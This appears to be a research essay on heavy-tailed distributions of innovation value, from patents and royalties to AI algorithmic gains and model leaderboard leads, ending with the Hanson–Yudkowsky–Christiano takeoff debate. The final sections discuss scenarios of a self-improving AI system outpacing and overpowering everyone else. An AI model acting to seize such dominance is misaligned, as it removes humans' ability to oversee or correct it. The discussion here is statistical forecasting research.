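In the best-known survey, *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997) asked West German and American patent owners what their patents were worth. The survey covered patents that the owners had applied for in Germany in 1977 and kept in force for the full term. The lognormal distribution fitted the upper tail of the values better than the Pareto or the Singh–Maddala.

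Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, analysed the patents alongside royalties, start-ups and new drugs. They plotted the logarithm of each value's rank against the logarithm of the value and fitted a straight line to the largest values, aiming for the top quarter of the observations. Under a power law, the steepness of that line is α.

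The last column of the table is a rough 95% range for α, calculated as if each slope were a Hill estimate from a true Pareto tail. A fitted line is less precise than the Hill estimator, so the real ranges are wider.

| Data | Observations | Share of value in the top 10% | Estimated α (values used) | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 (81) | 0.71–1.11 |
| US-origin patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 (63) | 0.34–0.57 |
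| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% | 0.71 (30) | 0.52–1.11 |
| Royalties at six universities, four separate years | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 (153–233) | 0.54–0.76 |
| Start-up investments, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 (136) | 0.83–1.17 |
| Start-up investments, Horsley Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 (285) | 0.81–1.02 |
| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 (13) | 0.53–1.80 |
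| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 (23) | 0.87–2.06 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 (17) | 0.92–2.59 |

Every estimate except those for drugs is below 1. If the true values are also below 1, inventions have no finite average value, and pooling more of them doesn't make returns predictable. But only the US-origin patents and the university royalties have ranges entirely below 1, and the four years of royalty data overlap heavily because the same licences pay year after year.

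Drugs may look less skewed for reasons unrelated to luck in research. Scherer and colleagues note that several patents often protect one drug, and that the drug figures use the same profit margin for every product. If the best-selling drugs had higher margins, the true tail would be heavier.

### A lognormal that looks like a power law

When Scherer and colleagues had individual observations, the full plots curved rather than forming a straight line, and a lognormal fit best in most of the samples. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had reached the same conclusion about royalties, drugs and start-ups.

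A lognormal can produce an estimate of α below 1 even though its mean and variance are finite. With σ = 2.5, the top tenth of draws holds 89% of the expected total, close to the 88% for the German patents. The Hill estimator applied to the top 81 of 772 such draws would give an α of about 0.84 on average, compared with the German slope of 0.87. The German figures are therefore what we'd expect from either a power law with α below 1 or a wide lognormal.

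In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) argued for the power law. They agreed that the distributions as a whole resemble lognormals, but thought the tails were heavier. They used two large sets of patent citations from the European and US patent offices, a small set of citations to patents on CT scanners, the Harvard royalties, and owners' valuations of patents in the Netherlands and the UK. For most of these they used the Hill estimator and chose k from the data, but the Dutch and British valuations came in ranges and needed a different method. Their estimates of α were about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations.

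The estimates for returns don't rule out a lognormal, because the lognormal with σ = 2.5 would give a Hill estimate of about 0.85 from its top 10% and 0.96 from its top 5%, both within Silverberg and Verspagen's range.

A curved plot doesn't prove that the distribution is lognormal either. Scherer and colleagues simulated 200 draws from an exact power law (a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5) and let neighbouring draws raise or lower each other's values, as patents do when they complement or replace one another. The plot of the adjusted values was distinctly curved.

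How heavy the tail looks also depends on when someone measures it. Scherer and colleagues followed an equal investment in each of 53 technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986 and survived to the end of 1995. The estimate of α from the 13 most valuable holdings fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.95 by 1991 and 0.72 by the end of 1995. The share prices moved roughly like random walks in percentage terms. Compounding many random percentage changes gives a lognormal whose σ keeps growing, so even companies that started with equal values would end up with very different ones.

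Much of the spread in these companies' values arose after they had gone public, which firms seldom do before at least one product is technically feasible. That makes it harder to treat research as a single draw. Scherer and colleagues also simulated firms that differed only in their chances of technical success, of reaching the market and of making an adequate return, with the chances based on data from 16 corporations. The top tenth of simulated firms earned only 24% of the profits, and the slope was 4.33. Differences in the odds of success can't explain the skew on their own, so the size of the available profit must vary a lot too.

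### Citations and stock prices

Citation data are far more plentiful than financial data. *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Innovation* (Harhoff, Narin and colleagues, 1997) found that, among 962 inventions, those with higher estimated values received more citations. Citations therefore contain information about value, but the two distributions needn't have the same tail.

If value were proportional to citations raised to the power β, the tail index of value would be that of citations divided by β. Tail indices of 4 for citations and 0.8 for value, from the middle of Silverberg and Verspagen's ranges, give β = 5, so a patent with twice the citations would be worth 32 times as much. More plausibly, most of the variation in value comes from things that citations don't capture, such as market size.

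Citations are also a flawed measure of how often people use an idea. Older patents have had more time to collect them. *Making Patent Citations Count* explains that a citation may reflect real technological reliance, a peripheral connection or a strategic decision about what to disclose, and that patent examiners add some citations themselves. *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks* attributes the shape of the citation distribution to ageing combined with preferential attachment, in which patents that already have many citations attract more. If so, part of the tail comes from how attention accumulates.

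In his argument about AI, Hanson uses the finding that citation distributions in most disciplines fall on one roughly lognormal curve once each paper's count is divided by its field's average. So these fields differ in their average citation count but have similar relative spreads. The relative spread in the value of discoveries could still differ between fields.

Researchers also disagree about the upper end of that curve. According to *Probability and expected frequency of breakthroughs* (2018), citation counts are lognormal even in the top 1%. The paper fits a power law to the 50th through 400th largest values of a lognormal sample. The two curves match over a long range but clearly separate at the few largest values. Those values determine the lead, so a power law can fit a citation distribution well and still give the wrong lead.

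*Distributions for cited articles from individual subjects and years* (2015) compares the lognormal with a "hooked" power law, which adds a constant to each count before applying the exponent. The hooked version was the better fit for urology articles and the lognormal for rehabilitation articles. Across the subjects studied, ordinary power laws fitted to the top of the data had tail indices of 1.2 to 3.1, while the hooked version had indices of 1.8 to 6.6. If the hooked version is the better description, ordinary power-law fits make citation tails look heavier than they are.

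Some power laws in patent data describe how unevenly patenting is spread across firms, rather than how valuable individual patents are. *Power Law Distributions of Patents as Indicators of Innovation* (2012) finds tail indices of mostly 1 to 1.5 for the number of patent applications per firm in 22 countries, but a firm can have many patents without any of them being valuable.

Stock prices give dollar values for a much larger set of patents. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues) estimated the value of patents issued to US firms between 1926 and 2010 from the stock market's response to news about them. Patents with higher estimates went on to receive more citations. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) found that the error in these estimates is negatively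 correlated with the patent's true value. If the error is the estimate minus the true value, as is usual, the method tends to understate the value of the best patents relative to the rest. A tail index calculated from the estimates would then be too high, making the tail look thinner than it is.

Patent values can also be estimated from renewal fees. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* describes how Pakes (1986) did this using the share of French, British and German patents that owners renewed at each age. An owner who pays a fee reveals that the patent is worth at least that much. But the owners of a good patent and a spectacular one both pay every fee, so the estimated gap between the two patents' values comes from the assumed distribution, not the data.

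### Tests that don't assume a power law

Analysts can use a maximum-to-sum plot to check whether a distribution has a finite mean. They put the values in random order, divide the largest value so far by the sum so far, and plot this ratio as each value is added. By O'Brien's theorem, the ratio settles at zero if the mean is finite and keeps jumping back up if it is infinite. To check for a finite variance, they square every value first.

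The plot may settle at zero only with far more data than anyone has. For 772 lognormal draws with σ = 2.5, it would typically end at about 16%, even though the mean is finite. Pareto draws with α = 1, whose mean is infinite, would give a similar figure.

Rojo and Ott's test uses the lead itself. When the failure rate approaches a positive constant θ, the lead multiplied by θ is roughly exponential with mean 1. The analyst doesn't know θ and has to estimate it. The test does this by taking the logarithm of the largest draw, finding the share p of draws above that level, and calculating

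estimate of θ = −ln(p) / ln(M₁)

For 1,000 exponential draws with mean 1, the largest might be 7, whose logarithm is 1.95. About 14% of draws exceed 1.95, which gives an estimate of 1, the correct value. The analyst then multiplies the lead by the estimate. If the tail were of the exponential kind, the result would exceed 3.0 only 5% of the time, so a result that high is evidence that the lead grows with n. A result below 0.05 would be equally unlikely and is evidence that the lead shrinks.

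The simulations show how often the test gives the right answer:

| True distribution | Correct result, 1,000 draws | Correct result, 20,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 77% | 93% |
| Power law, α = 5 | 30% | 46% |
| Lognormal | 50% | 66% |
| Normal | 9% | 10% |

Twenty times as much data helps surprisingly little because the test still depends mainly on one lead. Rojo and Ott therefore split the sample into blocks, apply the test to each block and add up the results. With 5,000 draws, using ten blocks raises the success rate from 58% to 99% for lognormal draws and from 10% to 52% for normal draws. Using too many blocks causes false alarms. When they split 500 draws from a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, into 25 blocks, the test wrongly indicated a growing lead 35% of the time.

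The test's result also depends on the units. For ten exponential draws with a mean of 100, the test wrongly indicates a shrinking lead 57% of the time, compared with about 5% when the mean is 1. The same patent values could give different results in dollars and in millions of dollars.

The test can't separate a lognormal from a Pareto, since the lead grows under both. Rodionov (2023) offers tests for this in *Location- and scale-free procedures for distinguishing between distribution tail models*. They compare the largest draws with a reference distribution whose tail lies between the two types, and one version is unaffected by changing the units or adding a constant to every draw. Rodionov applied the tests to rainfall, and they could be useful for the larger patent datasets.

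No test can make up for the shortage of extreme values. Heyde and Kou (2004) concluded, as Rojo and Ott report, that telling even a power-law tail from an exponential one may take tens of thousands of observations, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. The main reason is that an exponential-type tail can lie above a power-law tail until the values are very large.

For example, a draw from an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1 exceeds x with probability e^(−x). For a shifted power law with the same standard deviation, the probability is (1 + x/1.155)^(−3). One draw in a hundred exceeds 4.6 under the exponential but only 4.2 under the power law. Larger values are more likely under the power law only beyond the level that about one draw in 150 exceeds, so a sample of 1,000 has only six or seven draws in that region. The surveys of invention values have between 66 and 772 observations.

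### How little one lead reveals

Many arguments about technology rely on a single striking lead. Under a power law, the lead ratio r has density α r^(−(α+1)), which is 1/r² for α = 1 and 3/r⁴ for α = 3. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the observed lead favours α = 1 over α = 3:

(1/r²) / (3/r⁴) = r²/3

If the best result is twice as good as the second best, the lead favours α = 1 over α = 3 by only 4 to 3. A ratio of 5 favours α = 1 by about 8 to 1, so someone who started out thinking α = 3 was ten times as likely would still slightly prefer α = 3. Ratios below 1.73 favour α = 3, but never by more than 3 to 1, because near ties are common under both.

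Likelihood ratios from independent cases multiply, so three independent twofold leads favour α = 1 over α = 3 by 2.4 to 1, and ten favour it by about 18 to 1. On average, reaching 100 to 1 in favour of the true value takes about 5 independent cases if α is 1 and about 11 if it is 3. Telling α = 1 from α = 1.5 with the same confidence takes roughly 50 to 65. Repeated measurements of one race don't count as independent cases, and neither do several races led by the same team.

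Scherer and colleagues' sample shows how much the evidence from a single lead ratio can depend on one company. A $1,000 investment would have grown to $77,565 in Adobe and $74,130 in Concord Computing, the two best performers found in the original search. Their lead ratio is 1.05, which favours α = 3 by 2.7 to 1. But the search had missed Microsoft, where the same investment would have grown to $129,958. Including Microsoft raises the lead ratio to 1.68, which is almost neutral between the two values of α.

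A full ranking gives much more information about α than the top two results alone. If the tail is a power law, each scaled gap in the Hill estimator provides as much information as the lead from a separate contest, so a list of the top 51 results from one field is as informative as the leads from 50 fields.

### What holds under either tail

The German patents could have come from a power law with α = 0.87 or a lognormal with σ = 2.5. The table compares what the two imply for a group the size of the survey and for a million inventions.

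| | Power law, 772 inventions | Lognormal, 772 inventions | Power law, 1 million | Lognormal, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead ratio | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Average of total ÷ best | 5 | 7 | 7 | about 140 |

For groups of several hundred inventions, the choice between the two tails hardly matters. Under either one, the best invention is usually well ahead of the second best, and its absolute lead grows as inventions are added. The best invention also makes up a substantial part of the total value, and a small minority accounts for most of it. A company or university with a few hundred patents should therefore expect its income to depend on a handful of them.

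With a million inventions, the best one is still a sizable fraction of the total under the power law, but typically less than 1% under the lognormal. A large enough portfolio would have predictable returns under the lognormal, though with σ = 2.5 it would have to be very large. Under a power law with α = 0.87, the average return would never converge, however many inventions were added.

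## Sizes of improvements and leads in AI

The value of a patent depends on its market as well as on the invention. Researchers can measure the size of an improvement more directly in AI, by training one model with the improvement and another without it, then comparing how much computing power (compute) each needs to reach the same performance. Developers also release new models every few weeks, and their public scores show how much each model improved on the previous best and how far its developer led its rivals.

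One algorithmic discovery appears to account for most of the measured savings in compute, but those savings arrived gradually. On a broad index of AI capability, no single release accounts for more than about a fifth of the progress since 2023, and developers' leads over one another have mostly lasted weeks or months.

### How much each improvement saves

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the discoveries behind that gain. The figures here are from their later, revised results.

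One set of experiments began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. Each experiment replaced one modern component with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Change | Factor by which it reduces compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
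| Updating the model with the AdamW method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm as the normalisation method | 1.09 |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Every factor is below 2, and the combined gain is smaller than the separate gains suggest. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM network with the Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold saving. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the full modern model with an LSTM, they found a 7.9-fold saving. Four of the changes made since 2017 should together have produced a 3.55-fold saving but produced a 1.33-fold saving.

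Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best alongside others from the same period. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the combined figures depend on the method. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 7.9 for the whole package and 1.33 for the four recent changes, while individual training runs give 5.9 and 2.7.

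Algorithms are hard to treat as independent draws because the measured value of each one depends on which others are already in use. Their separate gains therefore can't simply be multiplied to get the total.

### A large discovery that pays out gradually

The benefit of moving from the LSTM to the Transformer grows with compute, unlike the benefits of the smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted the part of the error that no model can remove, then fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining error is proportional to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute.

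To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The saving is C divided by that amount, so it grows like C^0.28 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the fitted curves, the saving is a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high error and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

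The other discovery whose benefit grows with compute is a better way to divide a training budget between model size and data. Developers who followed a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues made their models too large for the amount of data. The "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 corrected this. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two recipes are about equally efficient at 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, but the older one needs about seven times as much compute as the newer one at 10²³.

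Extrapolating everything to 2023 compute gives a total saving of 3,360 times. Because the savings multiply, their shares of the total are naturally measured with logarithms. The Transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360 = 5.86/8.12, or about 72%.

| Source of the saving | Factor at 2023 compute | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
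| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

The last row includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other studies.

The total leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into units, for which Gundlach and colleagues cite uncertain estimates of up to 3 and 1.68 times, respectively. Adding both would reduce the Transformer's share from 72% to 60%. The share would also stay above half, at 59%, if the full 22,000-fold gain is right and the unexplained part came entirely from small improvements.

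The list gives much less information about the tail index, because the implied tail depends heavily on how much compute the analyst assumes. At 2023 compute, the Transformer's factor is 95 times the next largest, which would suggest an extremely heavy tail. In the small models used for the component tests, the Transformer's factor is about 6, only three times the factor for mixture-of-experts.

In the model of independent draws, a discovery has its full value as soon as someone makes it, but the Transformer's value rose for years as developers trained larger models. Efficiency can therefore grow steadily even with very few large discoveries, since one of them can move the frontier gradually over a long time.

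Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays constant at 2 times that of an ordinary Transformer. A trend line in efficiency therefore can't show by itself whether researchers are still finding new algorithms.

A late discovery could produce a much larger jump. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that offers a 3-fold compute saving today but would offer a 100-fold saving if researchers found it later, when they had more compute. By the same reasoning, if nobody had tried a Transformer until 2023, its first large-scale use could have brought most of the 352-fold saving at once. Forethought doubts that such a discovery would stay hidden for long, because with enough compute even a badly built Transformer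 would clearly beat an LSTM.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The scaling experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, but the conclusions concern models trained with far more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objected in its Gradient Updates newsletter that an earlier version of the results extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and that the pattern might change over that range.

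The estimated total saving is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents, 0.093 and 0.067. When Gundlach and colleagues varied that difference by 25% in each direction and kept the error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the saving ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they didn't fix that error, the saving ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe together still accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so their dominance is better supported than the size of the total.

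The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for both models and checked that one LSTM layer worked better than two, but they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

Other omissions make the gains look less concentrated than they are. Forethought cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold benefit at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold benefit at 10²⁰. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would lower the Transformer's share to 63%, but nearly all of the measured gain would then come from three discoveries whose value depends on compute.

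Holding compute fixed makes past progress look much slower. Using the earlier version of the results, Forethought puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400 times along the historical path of compute, but 155 times at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the gain at constant compute still comes from the original switch to the Transformer.

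Epoch AI's newsletter suggests better data as another explanation for fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newsletter's best guess, the two models would differ in efficiency by about a millionfold, which seems too much for design changes alone to explain. Developers have put great effort into filtering data and generating synthetic examples. In the year before the newsletter appeared, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need more compute.

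Improvements in data can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, so the method helps a follower more than a leader. If gains from data come from many separate improvements, the Transformer's share of all progress is smaller than 72%.

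Another gap in the evidence concerns training done after the initial pass through large amounts of text. Epoch AI lists estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for individual techniques of this kind, and of roughly 10 times for the first reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These estimates are much larger than the component gains in the table, but they come from comparing performance on particular tests. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

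### Steps between record-setting models

Model scores provide a separate sample of step sizes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the scores that Epoch AI published for 1 September 2026, the frontier rises from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The calculations below use those scores but are not Epoch AI's.

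Taking only the best model released on each day gives 17 steps, while treating same-day releases as separate records, from weakest to strongest, gives 22.

| | One record per day | Same-day releases counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 17 | 22 |
| Average step | 2.13 points | 1.65 points |
| Largest step | 6.6 points (o1-mini) | 6.0 points (o1) |
| Largest step as a share of the total rise | 18% | 17% |
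| Expected largest if steps are exponential | 7.3 points | 6.1 points |

The last row is the average step multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, as in Rényi's representation. If 17 exponential steps added up to the same total, the largest would exceed 6.6 points about 58% of the time. The steps are therefore about as uneven as exponential ones, and the size of the largest is not evidence of a heavier tail.

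That doesn't rule out a power law. The total rise is 5.5 times the largest step. For 17 Pareto draws, that ratio would average 3.4 with α = 1, 5.0 with α = 1.5 and 6.4 with α = 2. The Hill estimate of α from the five largest steps is about 2.1, but its 95% range, 0.7 to 4.4, is too wide to be much use. An α well below 1 fits poorly, but many other tails would fit.

The result changes if steps are grouped by idea. The two largest steps came from o1-mini and o1, early reasoning models that OpenAI released three months apart in late 2024. Together they added 12.7 points, or 35% of the total. If they count as one discovery, there are 16 steps, and exponentially distributed steps would produce a largest share that high only about 1 time in 40. Choosing the grouping after seeing the data weakens this evidence, as does the possibility that other releases may also share an idea. But release schedules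 clearly can split one large discovery into several smaller steps.

The gains from reasoning also came gradually. Epoch AI fits separate trends to record-setting models with and without reasoning, and finds growth of 14 points a year with it and 6 without. When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, the reasoning trend was about 4.7 points above the other. By the release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the gap was 8.3 points. Some of that widening may reflect developers shifting their effort away from models without reasoning.

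### What the index steps measure

The distribution of step sizes on the index depends partly on how Epoch AI constructed it. The newsletter treats it as plausible that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If so, the index is closer to a logarithmic scale than a linear one, and exponentially distributed steps on it would correspond to Pareto-distributed jumps in the underlying quantity.

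If some ability doubles every four months while the index rises 14 points a year, one doubling corresponds to 4.7 points. Exponentially distributed steps averaging 2.13 points are then equivalent to a power law with α of about 3.2.

Measurement error is also large compared with the steps. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of about three average steps. A model is more likely to set a record when its score is too high, so some small steps may be errors. Epoch AI also revises old scores as it adds tests. In July 2026, it ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first, with 161.3 points against 161.0 for Claude Fable 5. By September, Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 points, although neither model was new.

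AI models' scores also don't behave like independent draws from one distribution. If they did, the expected number of records among the 168 models in the July ranking would be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/168, or 5.7. Epoch AI counted 17 record-setting models after GPT-4. Later models use more compute, better algorithms and the lessons of earlier ones, so the distribution keeps shifting upward and the steps between records aren't a reliable estimate of the tail of research outcomes.

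### Leads between developers

In 8 of the 17 steps between records, OpenAI beat its own previous record, so those steps don't measure a lead over a rival. At release, new record-holders led the best model from any other developer by a median of 2.3 points, with leads ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 3 Opus to 7.5 for o1.

At 14 points a year, a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rate of 15 points a year for the period after April 2024, which gives nearly the same result. At the rate for models without reasoning, 6 points a year, the same lead would equal about 17 weeks.

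The conversion assumes steady progress from rivals, but they advance in steps as they release new models. The next table compares the conversion's results with the time until a rival's model scored higher than the one listed.

| Model | Lead over best rival at release | Lead in time at 14 points a year | Time until a rival scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 7.5 points | 28 weeks | 15 weeks |
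| o3 (April 2025) | 2.4 points | 9 weeks | 31 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.1 points | 12 weeks | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 2.0 points | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 5.8 points | 22 weeks | 7 weeks |

The two largest leads ended sooner than the conversion predicts, and the smaller ones lasted longer than predicted. Small differences in score can have a big effect on the last column. For example, Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks, but no rival passed o3 until Gemini 3 Pro did 19 weeks later.

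Rivals quickly closed o1's lead. DeepSeek-R1 cut it from 7.5 points to 3.0 within five weeks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to 0.9 after ten weeks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place after 15. Epoch AI argues in its newsletter that DeepSeek's result is less surprising if software improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of other models. The independent-draw model leaves out such copying.

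GPT-4 had the longest lead of any model, at 352 days. Epoch AI found that the median for later record-holders was about seven weeks. In those figures, a model's lead ends even when its own developer releases the model that beats it, so they understate how long companies stay ahead. By the September scores, first place passed from one developer to another nine times between GPT-4's release and June 2026. The nine developer leads that ended in that period had a median length of 12 weeks.

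OpenAI held first place for about 86% of those days, even though its leads were often small. If all developers had drawn from the same distribution, first place would probably have been shared more evenly. OpenAI's time in first place is easier to explain by lasting advantages or more frequent releases than by repeated luck.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic led with Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.8 points behind, or about three weeks of progress at the trend rate. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Moonshot and Google DeepMind came next, with 157.3 and 157.1 points, about four and a half months behind Anthropic.

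Among newer models, the top scores are still close on other scales. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported on 9 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both its general index and its coding index. Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable on the general index and about 60% as much on the coding index, so OpenAI was clearly ahead on results per dollar despite the tied scores.

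The gap between companies that keep their models private and those that publish them is wider. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, find an average gap of 8 index points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months, but the lag they report is four. The two measures can differ because the best score sometimes rises quickly for a few months, so a follower may be many points behind even if the leader passed the follower's current score only recently.

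## What the tail implies for sudden or gradual AI progress

Since 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Yudkowsky popularized a scenario in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before anyone else can react. The 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes this as taking days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects many teams around the world to share in it.

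Both appeal to the sizes of past discoveries, so much of their disagreement is about tails.

### A large gain from a simple method

Hanson thinks a team could jump far ahead only if AI were an exception to the pattern described earlier, in which most of the value in innovation comes from many small steps and citations have a similar spread in most fields. In a conversation with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he gave the example of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. Locomotives improved unevenly, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total gain. Big ideas also tend to need many small complementary ones before they work, which spreads out their benefits.

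Hanson pointed out that the size of the steps also affects how much warning people get. If powerful AI needs a single discovery that takes 200 years on average, there is a 0.5% chance of it every year, including the next one. If it needs many small steps, the total time might vary by only about 10%. That figure corresponds to about 100 equal steps, each taking a random time with a mean of two years. The chance of finishing within five years is then about 2.5% with one big step and practically zero with 100 small ones. (The 200 years is only an illustration.)

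Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, offered a counterexample. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI lab DeepMind, used one neural network where its predecessor had used two. It learned only by playing against itself, without the knowledge of Go that humans had accumulated over centuries, and became superhuman in three days.

Yudkowsky also took the program as evidence that one lab can get far ahead. He reasoned that if nobody else could quickly build an equivalent, then Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's private expertise or both must have given the lab an advantage. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing humans, without any system redesigning itself.

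Hanson replied that one big AI gain shouldn't change the estimated distribution of gains much, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the estimated distribution of earthquakes, but that two in a row would be stronger evidence. Likelihood ratios support his point about the second gain. One fivefold lead favours a tail index of α = 1 over α = 3 by about 8 to 1, and two independent ones favour it by 69 to 1. But a single lead can be strong evidence if it is large enough. A hundredfold lead favours α = 1 by more than 3,000 to 1. It's unclear how strong the evidence from AlphaGo Zero is, because Go ratings have no natural zero, so the ratio between two ratings isn't meaningful.

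Selection also weakens the AlphaGo Zero example, which people discuss because it was so striking. If someone looks at 20 independent fields with α = 3 and picks the one with the largest lead ratio, that ratio will typically be about 3.1. Taken alone, it would seem to favour α = 1 over α = 3 by about 3 to 1, even though α is 3 in all 20 fields.

The two largest steps on Epoch AI's index happened three months apart in late 2024, but both came from OpenAI's early reasoning models, so they are closer to one discovery than to two.

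Hanson accepts that AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks it was in line with the lumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He also thinks experienced researchers can list the simplifications that made Go easier than most real tasks. Yudkowsky agrees that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but argues that if general AI will advance slowly and need parts from many suppliers, narrow AI shouldn't have advanced this fast with so few parts.

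### Are power laws lumpy?

*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the word, raises the possibility that power laws are themselves lumpy, and that the case for a sudden takeoff holds even if AI is no lumpier than other fields.

If the values of discoveries follow a power law with α between 1 and 2, the best discovery can make up a small share of the total value and still be far ahead of the second best, as in the earlier example with α = 1.5. Hanson can therefore be right that small innovations supply most of the value, and people who fear a runaway leader can also be right.

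Hanson proposed testing whether citations are more unevenly distributed in machine learning than in other fields, and expected that they aren't. Even if he is right, the leader in machine learning could be well ahead of everyone else, because ordinary fields may have large leads too. The German patent data are compatible with an α below 1, which would produce such leads.

A company needs to beat only the second-best product to win a market, but an AI system would need more than half of the world's total capability to overpower everyone else combined, if capabilities add up. Among many draws, a single draw is very unlikely to exceed half the total unless α is below 1. Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario therefore needs either a very heavy tail or some process outside the model of independent draws. His main argument has always been about one such process, self-improvement.

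### Christiano's case for continuity

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concludes that someone will build a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI first, and that this version will transform the economy and warfare almost as much as the more powerful one would.

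Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would include four years of growth averaging about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

In terms of draws, Christiano's premise is that each new record is only slightly better than the one before, so the lead ratio is close to 1. This becomes true with enough draws if the tail is thinner than a power law, but it never becomes true under a power law. With α = 2, a quarter of new records are more than twice as good as the previous one, however many draws there have been.

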